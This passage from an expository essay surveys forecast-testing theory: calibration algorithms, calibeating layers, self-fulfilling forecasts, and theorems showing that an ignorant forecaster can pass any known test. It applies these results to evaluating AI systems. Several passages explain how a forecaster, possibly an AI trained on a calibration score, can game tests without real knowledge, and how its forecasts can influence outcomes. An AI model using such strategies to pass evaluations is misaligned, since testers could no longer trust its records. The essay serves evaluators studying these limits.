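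(y − p)⟨Φ(x, p), V⟩ ≤ 0 for both y = 0 and y = 1,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If Φ is continuous in p, the bracket can play the part of S(p), and the three cases of the proof supply the forecast.

This condition keeps the totals small. Each new round adds (y − p)Φ(x, p) to V, so the squared length of V grows by

2(y − p)⟨Φ(x, p), V⟩ + (y − p)²|Φ(x, p)|².

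The first term is never positive, and the second is at most M², where M is the greatest possible length of Φ. After T rounds the length of V is therefore at most M√T, and the average error on each check is at most M/√T. K29 is the version that uses a kernel to compute the products directly, so the list of checks can even be infinite.

A short lemma explains what this achieves. Let f(x, p, y) be any number that someone might calculate from a question, its forecast and its outcome, such as a penalty or the cost of a decision. Compare its value for the real outcome with its expected value for an imaginary outcome, drawn by tossing a coin that comes up 1 with probability p. Since y is either 0 or 1, the difference is exactly

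(y − p)(f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0)).

If the second bracket is a fixed combination of the listed quantities, with coefficients v, the average difference over T rounds is at most M|v|/√T. By any such measure, the real outcomes look as if they had been drawn from the forecast probabilities. Computer scientists call this property outcome indistinguishability.

Under the Brier score, for example, a forecast of p is penalized (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. The difference is 1 − 2p, so checking just the two quantities 1 and p is enough, and the bound after T rounds is √(10/T). The forecaster's Brier score will therefore be within 0.1 of the average of p(1 − p), the score its own forecasts imply, after 1,000 rounds, and within 0.01 after 100,000. A forecaster can meet this bound without scoring well, since one who says 50% every round also gets exactly the score its forecasts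 imply.

The guarantee also covers only the chosen measures. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% follows a rule that jumps at that threshold, so their losses may not match what the forecasts imply. Against the Oakes–Dawid adversary, they get wet on every rainy day and carry a useless umbrella on every dry one, even though the forecasts pass every continuous test.

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the method beyond yes-or-no events. In one example, the method forecasts daily rainfall in all fifty American states. The forecast is a full joint distribution, and it passes checks on each state's average and on how rainfall in each pair of states varies together. Yet on any day the distribution contains only 51 possible patterns of rain. This is not a realistic description of the weather, but it passes because the tests check only averages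 and pairwise products. Farina and Perdomo apply the same approach to text, where the forecast is a distribution over the next word or word fragment. Their bounds do not require a true distribution to exist, so a program that passes has matched the text only in the respects tested.

### Repairing an AI system's probabilities

Developers can use these methods as a layer between an AI model and its users. The model outputs a probability, the layer adjusts it based on past errors, and users see the adjusted number.

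The simplest such layer comes from Foster and Hart, who call it calibeating. Whenever the model outputs a probability, the layer replaces it with the share of events that happened among earlier questions where the model gave the same probability. If events the model gave 90% have so far happened 80% of the time, users see 80% the next time it outputs 90%.

Foster and Hart prove that after t questions the adjusted forecasts have a Brier score of at most

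R + b(ln t + 1)/t,

where R is the refinement part of the model's own score and b is the number of different probabilities it has used. The layer therefore removes almost all of the model's calibration error without losing its ability to sort cases. This holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes.

The proof rests on an identity for averages. Take the n questions on which the model stated one particular number. Let yᵢ be the ith outcome and mᵢ the average of the first i outcomes. Then

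Σ (yᵢ − mₙ)² = Σ (1 − 1/i)(yᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)².

The left side is the total penalty of someone who knew the final frequency from the start, which is this group's contribution to refinement. The layer can use only the average so far, so its total penalty is the sum of (yᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)². This exceeds the left side by the sum of (1/i)(yᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)², which is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≤ ln n + 1.

The earlier AI that says 90% when the chance is 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.170, of which 0.010 is calibration error. If the events are independent and the layer leaves the first forecast unchanged, the adjusted forecasts have an expected score of 0.168 after 100 questions and 0.161 after 1,000. The guarantee is weaker than this because it must hold even for the worst possible sequence. For a model that uses eleven different probabilities, the extra term is 0.087 after 1,000 questions and 0.011 after 10,000.

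If a model never states the same number twice, the layer has nothing to average, so developers would have to round the forecasts first or use a kernel. The layer can also be slow to adapt. If a model is overconfident one year and underconfident the next, the errors in the combined record may cancel, and the layer will leave the forecasts almost unchanged. The adjusted forecasts may still be miscalibrated, for instance if the running averages are all different. Foster and Hart give a randomized version that avoids this problem.

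*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibeating is exactly as hard as the standard learning problem of doing nearly as well as the best constant forecast, separately for each number the model uses. So no method can improve on the logarithmic growth in Foster and Hart's bound by more than a constant factor. The paper also gives the first method for yes-or-no questions that achieves this rate and is itself calibrated.

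Chen and colleagues' approach is especially useful when there are several models. Foster and Hart's simplest method for several models puts two questions in the same group only if each model gave the same answer to both. Three models with eleven possible answers each produce 1,331 groups, most of which would stay nearly empty for a long time. Chen and colleagues instead repair each model separately and then combine the results, giving more weight to those that have scored well. The penalty for adding models then grows only with the logarithm of their number.

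If the models need no correction, combining them can give a score close to that of the best one. Perdomo and Recht describe a defensive forecaster whose average Brier score over T questions exceeds that of the best of N models by at most ln N/(2T). With ten models and 287 questions, this bound is 0.004. However, the forecaster must learn each answer before making the next forecast.

A tester should know whether such a layer is present. A good calibration record may be due to the layer, in which case the model could behave quite differently without it. Users also see the layer's number instead of the model's, so that number is not direct evidence of the model's honesty.

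### A baseline that an informed model should beat

Defensive forecasting also gives testers a baseline. A tester can run K29 on the same questions as an AI system, using only the earlier outcomes, and compare the two Brier scores. K29 uses no hindsight, unlike a constant forecast set at the overall frequency of yes answers, which is known only after every question has resolved. If the AI system doesn't score better than K29, the test hasn't shown that it knows anything about the events beyond their past frequencies.

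A stronger baseline may use simple facts about each question. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) starts with a collection of weak predictors, which may each be only slightly better than guessing. Its forecaster is built to pass two tests, one for correlation between its errors and any weak predictor, and one for correlation between its errors and its own forecasts. When both correlations are small, no weighted combination of the weak predictors (up to a chosen total weight) can have a much better Brier score than the forecaster. The possible shortfall shrinks like 1/√T on every sequence, where T is the number of forecasts.

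Noarov and Roth tested the method on four real series of yes-or-no outcomes. It had the lowest Brier score on the electricity and room occupancy series, practically tied with the best methods on the airline series, and came within 0.001 of the best on the bank series. The competing methods that combine 100 learners took 20 to 66 times as long per round, because the defensive forecaster maintains only one learner.

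Noarov and Roth's method also shows where the weak predictors fail. If the method's errors stay large, the tester can weight each round by the size of its error, |y − p|. They prove that every weak predictor does hardly better than guessing under this weighting. The heavily weighted rounds seem to me the best place to look for real expertise, because a model that does well on them must be using something the weak predictors lack. A tester would have to confirm the result on new questions of the same kind, since choosing rounds by their outcomes favours any forecaster whose errors differ from the method's.

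Baselines of this kind measure performance only in relative terms. Perdomo and Recht stress that a guarantee of doing as well as the best simple rule is worth little if every simple rule is bad. The baseline is then easy to beat, so a forecaster that falls short of it has failed seriously.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

The theorem holds even if the outcome depends on the forecast, so the method is relevant to public forecasts, which can affect prices, voter turnout and policy. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can allow for the reaction to it and still be correct. For example, if drivers avoid a road when they hear that a jam is likely, the chance of a jam after a forecast of p might be 0.8 − 0.6p.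 A forecast of 50% would then be correct, because the chance would be 0.8 − 0.3, or 50%.

These proofs gave no way to find such a forecast when nobody knows how people will react. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that K29 can find one. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds and saves the rule used in each round. For every new case, it picks one of the saved rules at random. On any finite list of continuous checks, the expected error shrinks like 1/√n. This holds even when people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a threshold.

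Perdomo also gives an example in which a forecaster passes these tests but scores poorly. An event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 50%, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it will pass every continuous test as closely as anyone likes. But its Brier score is about 0.25, close to the worst that any constant forecast can get here. If it had always forecast 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and its score would have been 0.01.

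Comparing a forecaster with its rivals is misleading when forecasts affect outcomes. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who passes suitable checks does at least as well as a chosen set of rivals on the outcomes that followed its own forecasts, but those outcomes would have been different if a rival had made the forecasts. Vovk notes that the usual guarantees about a forecaster's losses apply to a "small" decision maker, one whose choices do not affect what happens next. A widely used AI system may not be small in this sense.

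Judging forecasters by the accuracy they could achieve through their influence would create a worse problem. A bank might have a 2% chance of failing if the forecast is 2% and a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%, because a high forecast leads depositors to withdraw their money. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier score is 0.0196 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. A forecaster that only minimized its expected score would therefore choose 99%, and the bank would almost certainly fail. Perdomo suggests that a penalty can instead account for which outcomes are desirable, but then someone has to decide which outcomes those are.

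A forecast can thus come true because someone made it, so passing every test does not show that it was harmless. An AI system that foresaw a bank failure and one that caused it could leave the same record of forecasts and outcomes. A tester can get some evidence of such influence by keeping a random selection of forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known. If events with published forecasts turn out differently from similar events with sealed ones, by more than chance would explain, publication is affecting the outcomes.

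## Why an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can defeat any announced bet that changes smoothly with the forecast. Between 2003 and 2008, economists proved that under five conditions no test can catch such a forecaster, however long the record. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing".

### A simple test and how to beat it

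*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a test that compares the average forecast with the frequency of the event. The tester picks a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and a minimum number of rounds. The forecaster fails if the two ever differ by at least the tolerance after that many rounds. With a high enough minimum, a forecaster who knows the data-generating law will almost never fail, whatever the law is.

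An ignorant forecaster can pass this test by choosing each forecast to offset its error so far. It says 50% on the first day. After that, it says 100% whenever its average forecast is below the frequency of rain so far, and 0% whenever it is above. If it rains on the first day, the forecasts total half a day less than the number of rainy days, so the forecaster says 100% next. If it rains again, the total is still half a day too low, and if it stays dry, the total is half a day too high. The gap is always half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast and the frequency of rain differ by only 0.005.

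This forecaster passes the test just by repeating the previous day's weather. A stricter test checks calibration at each stated probability, but an ignorant forecaster can pass that too if it randomizes its forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem shows that even stricter tests will not help.

### The five premises

The argument needs these conditions:

1. The test rarely rejects a forecaster who states the correct probabilities, whatever law the outcomes follow.
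2. The verdict depends only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes seen.
3. The forecaster knows the test.
4. The forecaster may randomize and has unlimited computing power.
5. The tester judges the forecaster alone, not against a rival.

If all five hold, some randomized strategy passes with high probability on every sequence of outcomes.

A tester could avoid being fooled by rejecting everyone, but that test would be useless, so the test must accept a forecaster who is right. Because the tester trusts no model of the outcomes, the test must do this whatever law governs them. Olszewski and Sandroni add that a tester with a very specific model might not need the forecaster at all. For example, if the outcomes were tosses of a single biased coin, the tester could estimate the bias from the record.

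The rule about issued forecasts is called the weak prequential principle. Olszewski and Sandroni's condition, "future independence", is slightly looser. When rejecting a forecaster on day 100, the tester may also consider what the forecaster would have predicted if the weather had been different, but only up to day 100.

Skeptic's betting game satisfies both requirements. If the tester rejects a forecaster when Skeptic's capital reaches 20, the chance of a wrongful rejection is at most 5% under every law, by Ville's theorem. The impossibility result therefore applies to any betting strategy that uses only the record, even one whose stakes jump as the forecast changes.

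An ignorant forecaster can sometimes pass even when the tester judges it against a rival. Foster and Vohra point out that if the forecaster knows the rival's method and how the tester will compare them, the comparison is another known test.

### The theorem and its error terms

Let ε be a limit on the probability that the test rejects a forecaster who states the correct probabilities, whatever the law. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any δ above zero, however small, an ignorant forecaster can draw a strategy at random before the first round so that, on every sequence of outcomes,

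probability of rejection ≤ ε + δ.

If a test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, someone who knows nothing can pass it with probability 94.9%. This probability comes entirely from the forecaster's own random draw, so it does not depend on how the outcomes arise.

The theorem also covers tests that seem to require knowledge. In one of Olszewski and Sandroni's examples, the tester lowers each forecast above 50% by, say, ten points and raises every other forecast by ten, so 80% becomes 70% and 20% becomes 30%. If the original forecasts are right, their likelihood will eventually be far higher than that of the altered ones, and the tester rejects the forecaster if this does not happen. An ignorant forecaster can still pass with high probability. One way to see why is that if events given 80% happen 80% of the time, changing those forecasts to 70% lowers their likelihood, whether or not the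 forecaster understands the events.

### The minimax argument

The proof extends Hart's argument about calibration to general tests. It sets up a game in which an adversary chooses the outcomes and the forecaster wins by passing the test.

1. Suppose the adversary must reveal in advance the probability with which it will choose each sequence of outcomes. Together, these probabilities form a law.
2. The forecaster calculates the chance of each event from this law and the outcomes so far, and announces it. Since the test rarely rejects correct probabilities, the forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
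3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every law the adversary might reveal. By the minimax theorem, it also has one randomized strategy that does almost as well against all of them, without knowing which law the adversary has chosen.
4. A fixed sequence of outcomes is also a law, one that gives this sequence a probability of 1. The guarantee therefore holds on every sequence.

Suppose a test has a single yes-or-no question, and the forecaster passes if the outcome is the one it called more likely. A forecast of 50% counts as "no". A forecaster who knows the event's probability passes at least half the time, so ε is one half. Any fixed forecast fails on one of the two outcomes, but an ignorant forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 60% passes half the time whichever outcome occurs.

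The deeper reason, Foster and Vohra suggest, is that the adversary gains nothing by choosing among laws at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between a wet climate, where it rains on 80% of days, and a dry one, where it rains on 20%. The combination is itself a law. It gives rain a 50% chance on the first day and later chances that depend on the weather so far. A forecaster who states these probabilities is correct under the combined law, so the test must usually let them pass.

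Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers only games with finitely many strategies, so Olszewski and Sandroni use a 1953 extension by Ky Fan. It requires that when a sequence of strategies approaches a limit, the chance of rejection does not jump up at the limit. Future independence guarantees this because if the test rejects a strategy on day 100, it also rejects every strategy that agrees with it up to then.

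The δ in the theorem comes from rounding. Olszewski and Sandroni let the forecaster use only a finite list of probabilities each day. The gaps between these probabilities shrink over time so that the rounding errors can't add up without limit over an endless record. With small enough gaps, rounding changes the probability of any event, including rejection, by less than δ.

### From fixed deadlines to endless tests

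Earlier work had shown that an ignorant forecaster can pass particular tests, mainly forms of calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved this for every test that ends by a fixed time and rarely rejects a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The test can use any rule to turn a record of forecasts and outcomes into a verdict.

Olszewski and Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster can still pass when the test has no deadline. In their test, the tester may reject the forecaster at any time, and the forecaster passes only if that never happens.

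Some tests never produce a verdict in finite time. For example, a tester may require the average forecast and the frequency of rain to converge, which no finite record can confirm or refute. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended the result to these tests, with the same error bound of ε + δ. His theorem covers all "Borel" tests, a class that includes practically any criterion a statistician would write down. Fan's theorem does not apply to them, so Shmaya treats the test as a game played round by round and uses a theorem by Donald Martin about such games. The result still holds if the forecaster predicts several rounds ahead each time.

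Shmaya's tester sees only issued forecasts, whereas Olszewski and Sandroni's may also examine some unissued ones, so neither theorem includes the other. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni let the tester inspect the forecaster's whole strategy, including its forecasts for the distant future. They prove that an ignorant forecaster can still avoid rejection, with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, for any number of rounds it chooses in advance, so it can prepare for a test that it knows will last 10,000 rounds. The impossibility result therefore still applies when a tester questions a copy of an AI system about other possible histories, if the test has a known deadline and must accept true forecasts whatever law generates the data.

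### How much depends on knowing the test

Choosing among several tests at random and keeping the choice secret does not help the tester if the forecaster knows the probability of each choice. As Foster and Vohra explain, a random mixture of tests that rarely reject the truth also rarely rejects the truth, and the forecaster can prepare for the mixture.

The forecaster may fail if it cannot anticipate the tester's choice. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two days of weather and four possible sequences. The tester secretly targets one sequence, and the forecaster passes unless that sequence occurs and the forecaster's strategy gave it a probability below 5/8. A forecaster who knows the true law passes with probability at least 3/8.

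An ignorant forecaster that knows the target sequence can give it a probability of 5/8 and pass every time. If it doesn't know the target, it can give only one sequence that probability, because two would add up to more than 1. However it randomizes, at least one of the four sequences has at most a 1/4 chance of receiving 5/8. If the tester targets that sequence and it occurs, the forecaster has at most a 1/4 chance of passing.

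Choosing the target at random would be less effective, because the actual weather would match the target only a quarter of the time and an ignorant forecaster would pass at least three quarters of the time. The tester's advantage comes from finding a test the forecaster has not prepared for. More generally, Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single randomized strategy can guarantee any positive chance of passing every future-independent test with an ε of one half.

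The premise that the forecaster knows the test seems to fit an AI system trained on the same score that a tester later uses. This is an inference, since the theorems do not deal with training. The forecaster only needs a strategy suited to the test, and training can produce one even if the system has never read a description of the test. The concern is greatest if the reward is a calibration measure and the system sees earlier outcomes, because training could then teach it to cancel past errors instead of learning about the events.

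The theorem still describes AI training only loosely. Training improves performance on questions like those in the training data, while the theorem's strategy works on every sequence. If the training score is a proper scoring rule, knowledge of the events improves the score, so training favors systems that learn about them. A system that answers every question before seeing any outcome also has no past errors to cancel. Even so, good results on the score used in training are weaker evidence than good results on a check the developers did not expect. Such checks may be hard to find, because testers use only a few standard measures and developers know them all.

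### What a pass is worth

A forecaster who knows the law also passes, so the theorem does not imply that every forecaster who passes is ignorant. Many ignorant forecasters fail because they never prepared for the test.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is informed, a 30% chance that it is ignorant but prepared, and a 20% chance that it is ignorant and unprepared. Informed forecasters and prepared ignorant ones each pass 95% of the time, while unprepared ones pass 10%. After a pass, the probability that the forecaster is informed rises from 50% to about 61%, because a pass nearly rules out an unprepared forecaster. The odds between an informed forecaster and a prepared ignorant one stay at 5 to 3.

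Financial penalties do not separate these two forecasters either. Suppose a client pays a fee for forecasts and fines the forecaster $1,000 if the forecasts fail a test with an ε of 5%. An informed forecaster expects to pay at most $50, so any higher fee will attract it. But an ignorant forecaster can keep its expected fine as close to $50 as it likes, so the same fee will attract it too. Olszewski and Sandroni show that this holds even if the ignorant forecaster judges the offer by the worst possible sequence of outcomes.

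### Passing without being useful

An ignorant forecaster's predictions may be useless. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example of a test that compares a forecaster with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark gives rain a 50% chance on each of ten days. The forecaster passes if it gave the actual weather a higher probability than the benchmark did.

There are 1,024 possible sequences. An ignorant forecaster picks one at random, rules it out, and forecasts as if the other 1,023 were equally likely. Each of those then has a probability of 1/1,023, just above the benchmark's 1/1,024. The forecaster passes unless the excluded sequence occurs, so it has a 99.9% chance of passing whatever the weather.

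On the first day, the ignorant forecaster's forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of 50%. Once the weather departs from the excluded sequence, it says exactly 50% every day after that. Its listeners learn nothing about the weather. If rain actually has a 50% chance every day, a forecaster who correctly says so fails because it only ties with the benchmark. The test therefore violates the premise that it should accept the truth, yet an ignorant forecaster can still pass it.

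Requiring a good score does not solve the problem when the tester doesn't know the law that generates the events. If a tester requires a Brier score below 0.20, a forecaster who correctly gives 50% for fair coin tosses will always fail, since its score is 0.25. The best score anyone can expect depends on how unpredictable the events are, which the tester doesn't know. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the logarithmic score and conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters but cannot validate a single forecaster against an unknown law.

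A user may care more about whether the forecasts improve decisions than about whether the forecaster is ignorant. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* observes that work on expert testing does not specify how anyone benefits from identifying an expert. In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya construct a test for a decision maker who already has a theory of the events. The test always passes a true theory. It can also pass an ignorant forecaster's false theory, but only when adopting that theory in place of the original would do no substantial harm.

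### Strategies that exist but may be impossible to use

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) stress in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that the impossibility theorems prove passing strategies exist but don't provide a way to construct them. Solving the game directly is infeasible even for a ten-day test, because there are too many fixed rules to randomize over.

For some tests, there is probably no shortcut. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test that reads the outcomes as binary digits. If the digits spell out a number followed by its prime factors, the forecaster fails unless it gave those factors a probability of at least ε after seeing the number. A forecaster that reports the true probabilities fails less than ε of the time, because it fails only when factors with a true probability below ε appear.

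Checking the factors is quick, because it only requires multiplying them and testing whether each is prime. To pass on every sequence, however, an ignorant forecaster must give substantial probability to the right factors of any number that might appear. Anyone could then factor a large number by giving it to the forecaster and drawing digits at random according to its forecasts. With an ε of 5%, the right factors would turn up after about twenty tries on average. Much of modern encryption relies on factoring being hard, so Fortnow and Vohra consider such a forecaster implausible. Calibration tests don't rule out ignorant forecasters in this way, because an ordinary computer can run the known methods for passing them.

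## Conditions under which a test can expose ignorance

The impossibility theorem needs all five of its premises, so a tester who can drop one may be able to expose an ignorant forecaster. The tester can keep the test secret, but this works only while the forecaster fails to guess it. The tester can also demand forecasts for histories that never happen, rely on limits to the forecaster's computing power, bring in a rival forecaster, or assume something about the law that generates the outcomes, though each of these options also has drawbacks.

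### Asking for the whole theory in advance

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, gave the first test that always accepts the truth and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. The forecaster must hand over a complete theory before the first round, with a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, constructed a more explicit test of this kind. A simplified version has three steps:

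1. The tester lists some weather sequences, beginning with "dry every day".
2. For "dry every day", the tester uses the theory to find the smallest number of days t such that weather that stays dry for t days and turns rainy later has a probability of at most 1/64. The tester does the same for the next sequence on the list with a limit of 1/128, and keeps halving the limit.
3. The forecaster fails if the weather follows a listed sequence for its t days and then departs from it.

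A theory with a 50% chance of rain every day gives six dry days a probability of 1/64, so t is 6 for "dry every day". If the first six days are dry and it rains later, this forecaster fails. A forecaster whose theory is the true law fails with probability at most 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32.

Suppose an ignorant forecaster draws its theory at random. Every theory has some t for "dry every day", because the chance that the first rain comes after day t shrinks to zero as t grows. Some number of days T is therefore at least as large as t for 99% of the theories the forecaster might draw. If the weather stays dry for T days and then turns rainy, the forecaster fails with probability at least 99%. The same argument works for every sequence on the list. If the list contains a continuation of every possible beginning, the weather can still expose the forecaster no matter how it begins.

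The test breaks the weak prequential principle because its result depends on forecasts that nobody issues. Suppose that under A's theory the chance of rain is 50% every day. B's theory is the same, except that after six dry days in a row the chance is 0% forever. The first five days are dry and it rains on the sixth, so both forecasters have said 50% six times. For B, though, t is only 5, because half of the 1/32 probability that B's theory assigns to five dry days is for weather that stays dry forever. B fails and A does not, because of what B would have said on day seven if day six had been dry.

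Dekel and Feinberg's proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, as a result, no researcher can work out whether Dekel and Feinberg's test rejects the theory, even if the theory is "50% every day" and the outcomes follow a simple repeating pattern. Olszewski and Sandroni's own test doesn't require the continuum hypothesis and comes with explicit formulas.

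Neither test limits how long exposure takes. An ignorant forecaster can choose its random theories so that exposure may take longer than any test it expects to face. Olszewski and Sandroni also concede that, for any finite list of probability laws, the forecaster can make its rejection unlikely on a set of sequences whose probability is as close to 1 as it likes under every law on the list. The sequences that expose it are numerous in a topological sense, but a tester who considers only a few laws plausible may expect never to see one.

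Passing a test also proves little about a theory. Dekel and Feinberg show that their kind of test can reject a theory in finite time, if the tester tolerates a small risk of rejecting the truth, but can never finally accept a theory. No test can catch every wrong theory. Suppose the outcomes look like coin tosses, but someone fixed them all in advance. The theory "50% every day" is then wrong, but a test that accepts it for real coin tosses must also accept it for some fixed sequences.

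### Can a frozen AI model supply the theory?

No weather forecaster could write down a forecast for every possible history. An AI model comes closer, though this is an inference, since neither paper discusses AI. If a developer freezes a model, fixes any random settings, and gives the tester a copy, the tester can enter any history and read off a probability, which makes the copy a theory in the required sense.

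A test that requires a model's forecasts for histories that never happened works only if the history contains everything the model uses. A model that searches the news has no definite forecast for such histories, so the tester would have to cut it off from outside information. The tester would then be testing a less informed forecaster than the one people use.

A frozen copy of a model makes it practical to obtain the theory, but I don't think it makes the test practical. The test needs the probability that the weather stays dry forever, and a tester can query the copy about only finitely many days. Stopping at a known deadline does not help, because the impossibility theorem then applies again, even if the tester can inspect the whole theory. Freezing a model also does not show that its forecasts are informed, since its developer could have drawn it at random from a set designed to pass.

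### Limits on computing power

In the impossibility theorem, the ignorant forecaster has unlimited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test reads the outcomes as a number followed by its prime factors, and fails a forecaster who assigned too little probability to the correct factors. The factors must be listed from the largest prime to the smallest, each followed by its exponent, so the only correct continuation after 12 is 3, 1, 2, 2 (3¹ × 2²).

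To see why the truth passes, let p(m) be the true probability that the outcomes begin with the number m, and q(m) the probability that the correct factors follow. A forecaster who states the true probabilities can fail only on numbers for which q(m) is below ε. Its chance of failing is therefore

Σ p(m)q(m) < ε Σ p(m) ≤ ε,

where the first two sums run over those numbers. (If there are none, the chance is zero.)

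An ignorant forecaster has no guarantee of passing the test. To pass on every sequence, it must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε, so anyone could use its forecasts to factor numbers.

The test would work even on data from one particular process. Suppose someone picks two large primes at random and publishes their product, then the primes. Fortnow and Vohra note that a forecaster who passes the test on this data can factor such products on average, which would break many encryption systems. But even a forecaster who knows exactly how the primes are picked would have to factor the product if they had not seen the primes, so the test accepts only forecasters who know the primes or can calculate them.

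Their stronger test uses an interactive proof, a procedure in which a powerful prover convinces a much weaker verifier that a statement is true by answering random challenges. The outcomes encode a statement, the challenges and the answers. After n outcomes, the forecaster fails if three things are all true:

- The answers would convince the verifier.
- The forecaster gave every challenge a very low probability, as it should if the challenges are random.
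- The forecaster gave the answers a joint probability of at most 1/n.

For almost all challenges, at most one set of answers is convincing. If the true probability of that set is at most 1/n, it will rarely appear, so a forecaster who states the true probabilities rarely fails. But when a real prover supplies the answers, an ignorant forecaster can pass only by giving the convincing set a probability above 1/n. Someone could then use the forecasts in place of the prover and produce convincing answers after about n attempts. Such a forecaster could solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that many of these are harder than factoring.

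Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, construct a test that a computer can run quickly but that no computer program is guaranteed to pass without the true probabilities, however long the program runs. An informed forecaster passes with high probability if the true probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. An ignorant forecaster that could solve it could pass every test that a computer can carry out and that rarely rejects a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

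These results rely on outcomes that are very hard to compute. *Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) proves that when a polynomial-time algorithm produces the outcomes, a completely uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that accepts informed forecasters. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The example of the two primes is probably consistent with this result, even though picking primes and multiplying them is quick, because the person who picks the primes knows them before publishing the product. That person can easily produce the next digits, which are hard to predict from the record.

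Another kind of test requires the tester to have more computing time than the forecasters. Fortnow and Vohra describe a tester who simulates a forecaster and writes down a target sequence, choosing in each round an outcome to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most 50%. The forecaster fails if the target occurs and it gave the whole sequence a probability below ε. After 20 rounds, that probability is less than one in a million. By targeting different forecasters in turn, the tester can build a single sequence that defeats every forecaster that runs within a given time limit. But everyone passes if the target does not occur, and I see no reason to expect rain, elections or product launches to follow such a sequence or to encode prime factors.

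### Comparing forecasters with one another

*On comparison of expert* (2017) argues that comparing forecasters is often more natural than testing one alone, because a tester who dismisses a single forecaster must rely on some other model, perhaps an untested one. The test in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) picks whichever of two forecasters gave the higher probability to the outcomes that occurred. If one of them knows the true law, then with high probability either the test picks that forecaster or the two forecast nearly alike in all but a fixed number of rounds. This number depends on the precision the tester wants, but not on the law or the rival's strategy.

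Disagreement exposes the uninformed forecaster by raising its expected penalty. If its forecast differs from the true probability by d, its expected logarithmic penalty is at least 2d² higher than the informed forecaster's. A gap of ten percentage points adds at least 0.02 per round. After 150 such rounds, the expected difference is at least 3, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1.

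The argument behind the impossibility theorem also fails when the test includes an informed rival. In the earlier example, where a coin toss chooses between a wet climate and a dry one, a lone forecaster can say 50% on the first day and be correct under the combined law. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that this no longer works beside a rival who knows which climate the coin selected and who, if it is the wet one, says 80% from the start.

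The penalty in this example is small. After three rainy days, the forecaster that began at 50% says 79%. It never falls behind by more than 2 to 1, because it gives every weather sequence at least half its probability under the actual climate. It still loses, but its forecasts are soon almost as useful as the winner's. It can do this because it knows that there are only two possible climates, which a forecaster that knows nothing would not know.

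Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, ask what a fair comparison should look like. They lay down three axioms:

- **Anonymous:** the result depends on the forecasts and not on who made them.
- **Error-free:** neither forecaster, by its own probabilities, expects the test to favor its rival strongly. If one of them is right, for example, the chance that its final weight is below 5% is at most 1 in 19.
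- **Reasonable:** if an event is sufficiently more likely under one forecaster's law than under the other's, that forecaster must have some chance of coming out ahead when the event happens.

They prove that essentially one test satisfies all three. If the forecasters gave the observed outcomes probabilities f and g, the test gives them weights of f/(f + g) and g/(f + g). These are the probabilities that a tester who started with equal confidence in each forecaster would assign them after seeing the outcomes.

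Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can pick the wrong forecaster. Suppose A forecasts a 100% chance of rain on the first day, B forecasts 90%, and both forecast 100% on every later day. If B is right, there is a 90% chance that it rains every day, in which case the test keeps picking A forever. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's weights would be 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B, which reflects how little the record distinguishes them.

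A forecaster can have a high weight without being good. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, a fair coin decides whether it rains, one forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the 60% forecaster has a weight of 0.993, although both forecasters are wrong.

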